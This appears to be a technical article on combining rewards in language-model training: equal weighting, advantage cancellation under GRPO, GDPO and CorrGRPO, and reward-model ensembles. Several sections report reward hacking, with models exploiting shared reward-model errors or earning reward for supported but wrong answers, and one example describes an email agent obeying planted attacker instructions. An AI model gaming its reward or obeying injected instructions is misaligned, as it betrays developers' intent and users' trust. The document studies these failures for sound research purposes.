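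### Which condition does each failure break?

The studies that made equal weights look so good started with the correct signs. Dawes reports an experiment in which he and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each dataset and found that, on average, these predicted about as well as models of the human judges. But they chose the sign of every weight beforehand so that each score would have a positive relationship with the outcome. They showed that the size of a weight matters little once its sign is right.

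Another of Dawes's examples shows the same thing with two variables. Among 27 people at Oregon who kept records of their relationships, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated at 0.40 with how happy they said they were, although neither rate was a significant predictor alone. It is obvious that arguments should be subtracted, but a researcher who added the two rates would have measured how much the couple interacted rather than how happy they were.

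Cancellation violates this condition. In the worked case, one component had a correlation of −0.3 with the target but was added with a positive weight. For two components that have a correlation of −0.2 with each other, Einhorn and Hogarth's bound puts the correlation between the equally weighted sum and the best weighted sum at 0.63 or higher, but it is actually 0.29. The bound fails here because it covers components whose best weight is zero, but not those whose best weight is negative.

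Dilution violates two conditions for safe equal weighting, even though it leaves the signs unchanged. Wainer's recipe discards predictors with little or no relationship to the outcome, and Einhorn and Hogarth's bound assumes that every pair of components has the same correlation. In the worked case, the average correlation between components is 0.3. If every pair had that correlation, the correlation between the equal sum and the best sum would be at least 0.73. It is actually 0.46, because only the two irrelevant components correlate with each other.

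An equal sum keeps one weak guarantee in both failures. Dawes points out that when components correlate positively with an outcome, their equal sum is at least as accurate as they are on average. (This holds as long as the average correlation is positive.) In the cancellation case, the components' average correlation with the target is 0.1 and the sum's correlation is 0.16. In the dilution case, the average is 0.2 and the sum's correlation is 0.27. A developer who already has one good component should compare the sum with that component, not with the average.

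For two standardised components, the sum beats the better one only if

r₂ > r₁(√(2 + 2ρ) − 1)

where r₁ is the better component's correlation with the target. If the components are uncorrelated, the weaker one must be at least 41% as accurate as the stronger one. If they correlate at 0.5, it must be 73% as accurate, since more of what it measures is already in the sum.

Wainer's other condition, that the components correlate positively with each other, keeps the choice of weights from mattering much, but the sum can be accurate without it. Two components that each correlate at 0.4 with the target produce a sum that correlates at 0.46 with the target if they correlate at +0.5 with each other, and at 0.80 if they correlate at −0.5. In the second case their errors offset each other while their signals add up, so a negative correlation between two reward models does not prove that their signals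 cancel.

Dawes also recommends equal weights for the common case where nobody can measure the outcome, because people know whether a higher score is better even if they can't say how much it matters. His example is choosing graduate students for their eventual professional fulfilment, which would take at least twenty years to observe. A developer who lacks labels is in the same position, except that the direction may be less obvious. Few people doubt that good grades are a good sign, but whether a higher safety score means a better answer can depend on the question. Checking a direction takes much less data than fitting weights for many components. With 100 labelled responses, a true correlation of −0.3 would be about three standard errors from zero.

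### Components that the best sum subtracts

A component may need a negative weight even if it isn't negatively correlated with the target. Statisticians call such a component a suppressor variable because it removes irrelevant variation from another component.

Suppose a reward model's score is t + s, where t is the target and s is a preference for length that is independent of t and has the same variance. A second component measures only s. It is useful even though its correlation with the target is zero, because subtracting it from the first component leaves exactly t and raises the correlation with the target from 0.71 to 1. Adding it instead gives t + 2s, and the correlation falls to 0.45.

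Suppressors can also have a positive correlation with the target. Suppose that one component correlates at 0.6 with the target, another correlates at 0.2, and the two correlate at 0.6 with each other. If the second component were related to the target only through the first, its correlation with the target would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The actual correlation is lower, so at any given level of the first component, a higher score on the second predicts a lower target. The best weights are 0.75 and −0.25, which give a correlation of 0.63 with the target, compared with 0.60 for the first component alone and 0.45 for the equally weighted sum.

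Checking each component's correlation with the target separately is therefore not enough. Dawes sets a stricter condition, that a higher score on each variable should predict a higher outcome whatever the values of the others. Wainer's recipe is less strict, but he warns that negative weights that remain after the predictors are oriented to correlate positively with the target may indicate suppression and should be examined.

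### Is it a trade-off or a fault?

Someone who adds helpfulness and harmlessness scores might object that the two are supposed to conflict, because a fuller answer to a dangerous question is both more useful and more dangerous. The sum is meant to balance them, so if it hardly changes when one score rises and the other falls, the responses may be about equally good.

McClelland's analysis supports part of this objection. He argues that conflict is normal when people choose between options, because they immediately rule out any option that is worse than another in every respect. Among the options that remain, being better in one quality means being worse in another, so scores on those qualities correlate negatively even if they did not across all the original options. In his simulations of two qualities under various plausible trade-offs, the correlation among the remaining options ranged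 from −0.73 to −1.

He concludes that the case for equal weights does not carry over from prediction to choice. With a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights would account for only about 12% of the variance in the options' true value. Yet the option that equal weights select in this example has 90% of the best option's value, because the remaining options are all fairly good. A low correlation with the target can therefore exaggerate the harm if the composite is used only to pick one option from a good set.

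The Denver police faced a higher-stakes trade-off when choosing ammunition in the 1970s. They wanted bullets that would stop a person from firing back, and critics wanted bullets less likely to maim or kill. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts score the available bullets on both qualities, then weighted the qualities equally because the two sides could not agree on weights. According to Dawes, the bullet they found was better than the existing one on both qualities, and the city adopted it. He presents this as a success for equal weights.

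McClelland is less impressed, noting that only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under any positive weights on stopping power and avoiding injury. One had the most stopping power, another was the safest, and the third was a compromise, which equal weights selected. For someone who believed that stopping power deserved 70% of the weight, the compromise had only 65% of the value of the best bullet. Equal weights gave stopping power too little weight for that person, but different positive weights would have fixed the problem because a higher score on either measure still meant a better bullet, other things equal.

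For such cases, McClelland suggests ranking the qualities by importance and deriving the weights from the ranks. In a car-buying example with 24 cars and 11 attributes, equal weights selected a car that scored 13% lower than the best one under the Automobile Club of Southern California's own weights. Rank-based weights selected the best car. A developer who knows only that correctness matters more than tidiness knows enough to improve on equal weights.

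Unlike a trade-off, a fault can't be fixed by any positive weight. Holding the other scores fixed helps distinguish the two. If two responses have the same helpfulness score and careful readers usually prefer the one with the higher safety score, the safety score points towards the target. Its conflict with helpfulness is then a trade-off, and the remaining question is how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth. But if readers usually prefer the response with the lower safety score, the sum is using that score in the wrong direction. With two components, any positive weight on it then makes the composite less accurate than leaving it out.

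In the cleaning-products example, the safety classifier's low score for the plain warning is a fault by this test, because naming the toxic gas is part of what makes the warning good. The same classifier might work well on a request for instructions to make the gas. If its score correlates with the target at 0.4 on 70% of prompts and at −0.4 on the other 30%, and its spread and average are the same on both, the overall correlation is still 0.16. The developer would see a weak but useful component and miss the prompts where it works against the target. Subtracting the score everywhere would help on those prompts but hurt on the other 70%.

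When two responses have opposite scores but the same total, readers' preferences can also show whether the sum has lost information. The equal totals are appropriate if readers have no consistent preference between the responses. If readers consistently choose one, the sum is missing something that matters to them, and the comparison at fixed helpfulness shows whether the weights are wrong or the safety score points in the wrong direction.

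## How do rewards cancel when several of them train a language model?

Best-of-n sampling and flagging use the composite score directly. Training usually rescales it first, comparing each response only with others the model wrote for the same prompt. A difference between responses can therefore disappear either when the training program adds the rewards or when it rescales the total.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

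DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe how developers usually apply it to several rewards. For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses.
2. The program scores every response on every reward and adds each response's scores into a total, R.
3. It subtracts the group's mean total from each response's total.
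4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantage.
5. It raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in a response according to the advantage. A limit stops any one step from changing the probabilities too far.

Steps 2 to 4 give response j the advantage

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The group mean replaces a second model that older methods had to train to predict how well a typical response would score. The invented group below has one reward for a correct answer and one for correct format. Its standard deviation is calculated with the number of responses minus one as the divisor, the convention that reproduces the published GDPO figures.

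| Response | Correct | Format | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.22 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.22 |

Response B is correct and response C is wrong, but equal weights give both the same total reward and an advantage of zero, so this training step reinforces neither.

### Differences that disappear

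Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, start with the smallest case: the model writes two responses, and each response gets two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The table shows the advantages under GRPO, under a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and under their own method, GDPO.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO, before its final step |
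|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues object that the update should be stronger when one response meets both requirements and the other meets neither than when one leads by a single point. GRPO loses that difference in size, but the better response still gets the positive advantage in every row. The division causes this loss by turning any two unequal totals into −0.71 and 0.71, and it would do the same with a single reward.

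Equal totals can cause a more serious loss of training signal when the responses behave very differently. Suppose a model acts as an agent that reads a user's email, and one message contains an attacker's instructions. One reward is 1 for completing the user's task, and the other is 1 for resisting the attack. Two responses complete the task but also obey the attacker, while a third refuses to do anything. The task rewards are (1, 1, 0) and the security rewards are (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1, every advantage is zero, and the prompt has no effect on the model.

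This cancellation is a fault only if the developer values one quality more than the other, in which case the weights need changing. A response with both qualities would have a total reward of 2 and get a positive advantage, but the model has to write one before training can reinforce it.

The same thing happens with scores that can take any value. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained image-captioning models using separate rewards for precision, coverage and language quality. They prove that if the other responses in a group stay fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on the total of its rewards.

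A factor that multiplies every reward in the group also disappears. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can cancel a bonus. Models trained to answer questions about videos often answer from a single frame without following the motion. An earlier method, T-GRPO, offers a bonus when the model does better on the real video than on one with shuffled frames. If every correct response in a group gets the same bonus C, its reward rises from 1 to 1 + C. The standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean are then both multiplied by 1 + C, so the factor cancels when the difference is divided by the standard deviation. With a bonus of 0.5, rewards of (1, 1, 0, 0) become (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0), but the advantages are (0.87, 0.87, −0.87, −0.87) in both cases.

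This is exact only if the factor multiplies the whole total. If the total also includes a format reward, the bonus makes correctness count more relative to format, and the division does not remove that change.

Du and colleagues avoid the problem by training on two sets of responses, one to the original video and one to a flipped or reversed copy. The change to the video should alter the answer to a question about motion but not the answer to one about colour. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of videos that need different answers, counting a pair only if the model got both right.

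| Training method | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| None | 45.4% |
| GRPO | 48.2% |
| T-GRPO | 49.8% |
| GRPO with twice as many responses per prompt | 50.2% |
| Their method, with the bonus but no updates from the altered videos | 48.8% |
| Their full method | 54.8% |

The fifth row is the closest to a direct test. Its bonus multiplies the correctness reward by a factor common to the group, and it scores only 0.6 points higher than plain GRPO. Removing the bonus from the full method lowered the score from 54.8% to 51.2%. The full method divides the rewards for both sets of responses by one shared standard deviation, so a factor that affects only one set doesn't divide out completely. Each result is a single figure without a range, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

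### Normalising each reward before adding

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. Like the method that Ichihara and colleagues tested, it standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

Aⱼ = (r₁ⱼ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + … + (rₙⱼ − mean(rₙ)) / std(rₙ)

GDPO then normalises the sums across all the prompts in the training batch, so that advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without this step.

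They compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. For tool calling, they trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. The format reward was either 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. For mathematics, they trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. One reward was 1 if the answer was correct, and the other was 1 if the response stayed within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the tool-calling results, averaged over five training runs, and the results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

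| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
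| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GDPO did better than GRPO in every row, but no trained model matched its own starting accuracy, so shorter answers still came with some loss of accuracy. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer over-length responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one.

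With either method, the 1.5B model reached nearly the maximum score for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7B model had little effect on how often it stayed within the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

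The coding experiment trained the 7B model on 24,000 problems for 400 steps. With rewards for passing tests and for length, the average share of tests passed on four benchmarks was 63.4% for GDPO and 60.9% for GRPO. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the averages were almost identical, at 62.0% for GDPO and 61.9% for GRPO, but GDPO produced fewer responses over the length limit (12.1% against 15.5%) and fewer with bugs (12.8% against 14.2%).

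These results are stronger evidence that GDPO works than that the explanation for why it works is correct. In tool calling, the correctness reward's range was six times as wide as the format reward's, so normalising them separately probably gave format more influence. Some of the gain could come from that change in effective weights rather than from restoring lost distinctions.

Skipping the division also preserves the difference between a one-point and a two-point lead, but it did not help. The 1.5B model trained this way had an accuracy of 29.3% and never produced the correct format. A likely reason is that GRPO's division gives a full-sized update even to groups that differ only in format. Without the division, those updates are small compared with those from groups with large differences in correctness.

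### Does GDPO prevent cancellation?

Liu and colleagues discuss three responses that each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them no advantage. They note that these totals may come from rewards like (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for which "GDPO would yield non-zero advantages". That is true of each reward separately, but not of their sum with equal weights. The normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every response.

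The batch step leaves all three advantages at zero. Normalised rewards average zero within every group, so the batch mean is also zero. Subtracting it from an advantage of zero and dividing by the batch's standard deviation still gives zero. Some programs weight the batch mean by response length, which could shift all three advantages slightly, but by the same amount. The email agent therefore learns no more from its three responses under GDPO than under GRPO.

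The table compares the two methods on this group and three other invented ones. GDPO's advantages are those before the batch step.

| Rewards | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.99) | 1, 1, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0) and (−0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 1.10, 0.55, −0.55, −1.10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
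| (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.13, −0.13, 0.13, 0.13 |

In the second row, the rewards almost cancel. GRPO turns a difference of 0.01 into a full-sized update, which is hard to justify if the difference is noise. GDPO removes the difference.

In the third row, GDPO creates a cancellation. Suppose the rewards are the accuracy of an answer and a small penalty for each web search. More searching produces better answers, and the gain in accuracy always outweighs the added penalty, so the totals rank the responses by accuracy. GDPO gives the penalty the same spread as accuracy, and the two cancel completely. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have a correlation of −1 within the group, whatever their original sizes. In a group of two responses, it happens whenever each response is better on one reward.

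In the last row, every response earned exactly one point, but GDPO scores the third and fourth higher. Two responses earned the first reward, so its standard deviation is 0.58 and a point on it is worth 1/0.58, or 1.73. The other two rewards each went to one response, so each has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a point is worth 2. The developer gave all three rewards equal weight and did not choose this ranking.

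Rewards can differ more in how much they count when the group of responses is larger. Suppose 8 of 16 responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and only one response, a correct one, exceeds the length limit.

| Response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong, within the limit | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct, over the limit | −0.85 | −2.78 |

Fifteen of the 16 responses earned the length reward, so its standard deviation is only 0.25 and a point of length counts for 4, about twice as much as a point of correctness. GDPO therefore discourages the long correct answer far more than the wrong ones, which may help explain why its models broke the length limit so rarely. If almost every response earned the correctness reward instead, the same arithmetic would give correctness the larger weight.

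Liu and colleagues counted the distinct advantage values for various numbers of responses and rewards, and found that GDPO produces more of them than GRPO. But a distinct value isn't necessarily one that the developer intended, and GDPO still gives some different combinations of rewards the same advantage. In the first worked group, half the responses earned each reward, so a point of correctness and a point of format raise the advantage by the same amount, and B and C both get an advantage of zero under GDPO too.

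### What negative correlation does to the size of an update

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is smaller when the individual rewards have negative covariance. The table shows this effect for two rewards that each have a variance of 1.

| Correlation between the rewards | Standard deviation of the total | Advantage of a response one point above the mean |
|---|---|---|
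| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.9 | 0.45 | 2.24 |

*CorrGRPO* presents this as a useful feature of GRPO, because redundant rewards lead to smaller updates. The benefit is less clear when rewards conflict, because GRPO then enlarges whatever remains after they partly cancel, whether it is signal or noise.

The paper's concern is that rewards with a large scale can determine the denominator almost alone. In its example of four responses and three rewards, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but the variance of the third makes up 91.1% of the total's variance. The strong correlation therefore hardly affects the size of the update. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation:

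Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean(R)) / √(sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

CorrGRPO corrects the influence of scale on the advantage's denominator but leaves the numerator unchanged. The paper proves that each group's advantages are a positive multiple of GRPO's, so CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt counts but not which of its responses the update favours. An advantage of zero remains zero, and a safety score with a tenth of the spread of a helpfulness score still has little effect on which responses have the higher totals.

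CorrGRPO's updates also depend on the units of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, GRPO's advantages stay the same, but CorrGRPO's grow tenfold because correlations have no units and so can't cancel the factor of ten. The bonus that divides out in GRPO would therefore make CorrGRPO's updates larger, without changing which responses they favour.

CorrGRPO's denominator can become very small when rewards are almost perfectly opposed. In the web-search example, the correlation is exactly −1. With the small constant that the published code uses to prevent division by zero, the advantages would be about 200 and −200. Such a correlation is unlikely in a large group with varied scores. At a correlation of −0.9, the same totals would give advantages of about 0.45 and −0.45.

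*CorrGRPO* compares the method with GRPO on three tasks, but with GDPO only on coding. For the coding task, the researchers trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 programming problems with seven rewards, weighted from 0.05 to 0.60. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
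| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size, while GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only at 7B. On the 228 test problems from the same source as the training data, the 7B model solved 55 with CorrGRPO, 37 with GDPO and 36 with GRPO. At 0.5B the counts were 9, 8 and 7, so those differences could easily be chance. With CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO's final step, the 7B model's average fell slightly, from 48.88% to 48.21%.

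For tool calling, CorrGRPO raised the share of completely correct calls by 1.4 to 4.2 points on a test set of 80 examples, where 1.4 points is about one example. On a separate benchmark, the gains over GRPO were 1.1 to 3.9 points.

The third task is the email agent's problem, with equal weights on completing the user's task and resisting planted instructions. The researchers trained three models in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for such attacks, and measured both qualities with a joint score. On held-out AgentDojo cases, CorrGRPO raised the 3B model's score from 60.1% to 89.6% and the 7B model's from 84.5% to 86.0%, but slightly lowered the 8B model's, from 80.3% to 79.6%. The 3B model's gain came from completing more tasks, while attacks on it succeeded slightly more often than under GRPO (1.5% of the time, compared with 0%). On a separate benchmark, InjecAgent, attacks succeeded less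 often against all three models, with the rate at 7B falling from 13.5% to 6.2%.

CorrGRPO leaves the direction of each group's update unchanged, so these gains cannot come from restoring cancelled signals within a group. They could come from a better balance between prompts, as the paper argues, or partly from the smaller steps that the new denominator often produces. When two 0-or-1 rewards are uncorrelated and half the responses earn each one, CorrGRPO's advantages are about half the size of GRPO's. The paper also reports that responses from its models often stayed more varied during training, and suggests that this helped the models find better responses.

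### A linear reward that paid for the wrong things

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a failure in ordinary practice. (The book's subtitle is *What Broke & Why*.) He trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- how closely the answer overlapped with the reference answer
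- whether the retrieved text supported the answer
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands

A wrong answer could still earn the points for supporting text and avoid all three penalties. At step 500, about 26.8% of the model's answers on held-out questions matched the reference exactly. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the retrieved text supported about 88% of answers, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302 as responses became too long. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that the structure of the reward caused the collapses, and made the other four terms depend on correctness.

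This is compensation rather than cancellation, as in the run by Yuan and colleagues. The cause of the collapse is less clear. In a later comparison, a model trained on the ungated sum got worse but did not collapse, while one trained on correctness alone collapsed and made far too many searches. The extra terms therefore seem to have kept training stable, even though they also gave the model an easier way to earn reward.

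Verma also tried normalising each of the five terms before adding them. He calls this GDPO too, but distinguishes it from NVIDIA's version. None of his four variants did better than his gated sum. He blames correlation between the terms, which partly cancel once normalised because good searching tends to improve the answer and its support but also uses more resources.

The web-search example shows how rewards can cancel, though correlation between rewards isn't enough to cause it. Accuracy and support rise together, so they reinforce each other in the sum, and only the search penalties oppose them. Normalising gives those penalties as much spread as accuracy unless the developer lowers their weights. The runs are weak evidence for this explanation because one of the four crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory at about step 213.

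## Does averaging several reward models keep the signal and remove the errors?

The rewards in the previous section measured different qualities, such as correctness and length. Developers also train several reward models for the same target and average their scores, hoping that the models agree about the target but have different errors. Averaging works better when the models share fewer errors, and it assumes that every model's score rises with the target.

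### How much error an average keeps

Suppose each of K reward models gives the score xᵢ = t + eᵢ, where t is the target and eᵢ is that model's error. Every error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The average score is t plus the average error, so the target keeps its full strength. The sum of the errors has K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and averaging divides their total by K²:

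[Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ²] / K² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/K]

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the share of a single model's error variance that remains.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 20 models | No limit on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% |

If the target and each model's error are normally distributed with equal variance, best-of-16 selection with one model raises the target by 1.25 standard deviations. Averaging five models raises it by 1.61 if their errors are independent, but by only 1.36 if their errors correlate at 0.6.

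*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a convergence rate for averaged ensembles and uses it to explain why averaging reduces exploitation of reward errors. The average approaches the true reward only if r is zero in the formula above.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shared error. If every model scores all responses to a prompt too high by the same amount, the ranking of those responses stays the same. But if every model gives extra points for length, the ranking changes, and a search for high scores can exploit the error even after averaging. This error doesn't show up as disagreement between the models, because they all share it.

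### When the score rises and quality falls

Optimising a score too hard can make responses worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. When they optimised a language model's responses against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

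They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 when n is 16. If d is the square root of that number, the gold score changes by

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000.

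Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall. If the error is independent of the target and both follow bell curves, each extra point of proxy score brings an average gain in the target of

Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

In this calculation, the expected gain in true reward per point of measured reward is always positive. It is 0.5 when the true reward and the error have equal variances, and averaging five models with an error correlation of 0.6 raises it to 0.60. Averaging therefore yields more true reward per point, but the calculation doesn't show that it prevents overoptimisation. As Gao and colleagues point out, a falling gold score means that the noise has a different distribution from the one assumed or that something else is going wrong.

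### Five copies trained on the same labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and sets of five proxies. The proxies in each set started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

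They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean
- the lowest of the five scores (worst-case optimisation)
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models (uncertainty-weighted optimisation)

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not. All five proxies were trained on the same reversed labels, so they probably shared some of the resulting error.

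The researchers also trained the language model with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method than GRPO. The cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

### Errors from a common pretraining run

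Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained model are too similar, so they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models from a single pretraining run with ensembles from five separate runs.

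The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they picked the preferred summary of a Reddit post 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

The table shows how often the summary selected by best-of-n beat one from the original model, according to a larger reward model.

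| Scoring method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

Taking the mean score usually worked as well as any other rule, or nearly as well, while taking the lowest score was generally worse. That differs from the results of Coste and colleagues, perhaps because Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 responses instead of 12,500. Taking the lowest score can also fail because reward models have no natural zero. One model may score every response to a prompt lower than the others do, and the minimum then depends only on that model. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by training each reward model to keep the sum of its scores for each pair of responses near zero.

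Even in ensembles built from different pretraining runs, the reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning on the mean score, about half the model's answers in a dialogue task contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the target was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong. Training on individual reward models caused similar changes.

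Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves responses into areas where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way. If r is measured on ordinary responses, it may therefore be too low for the responses that training produces. In their experiment, the reward models' rankings agreed less as training went on, but the models still shared the preference for long summaries, so a low average correlation does not rule out a shared error.

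Correlations between pairs of models also do not determine how often all of them fail together, a point that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* attributes to Chen (2026). Suppose three judges each wrongly approve half of all bad responses, and every pair of judges has uncorrelated errors. All three might approve the same quarter of bad responses, or there might be no bad response that all three approve. The error variance of their average is the same in both cases, but a search can find a bad response that all three approve only in the first case.

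### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments also found that averaging has limited benefits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics using other models' judgements of its solutions instead of an answer key. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

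*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that 15 models shared many of their errors on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Voting on answers differs from averaging reward scores, but shared errors weaken both.

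Much of the later work on ensembles has tried to make them more efficient. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one model and differ only in their final layers or in small added modules, and others that average the models' parameters instead of their scores. These methods save memory or computing time, but models that share a pretrained base cannot differ in what they learned from pretraining. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses five reward models from one pretrained base as its standard ensemble for comparison.

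A weak member can also make a combination worse. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined a reward model trained on people's choices between responses with one trained on ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. They tested the combination on prompts unlike those in the training data. The gold score rose steadily in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, the combined score did worse than the first model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the second model's lack of good training data. The result fits the earlier arithmetic for two components, in which a weak enough one makes the sum worse than the stronger one alone.

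### Where overoptimisation begins with two rewards

Reward models that measure different qualities may stop being useful at different points during optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) claim in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the correlation between reward models strongly affects where overoptimisation begins.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used the average of six other measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They called the reward's value at the peak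 its proxy point.

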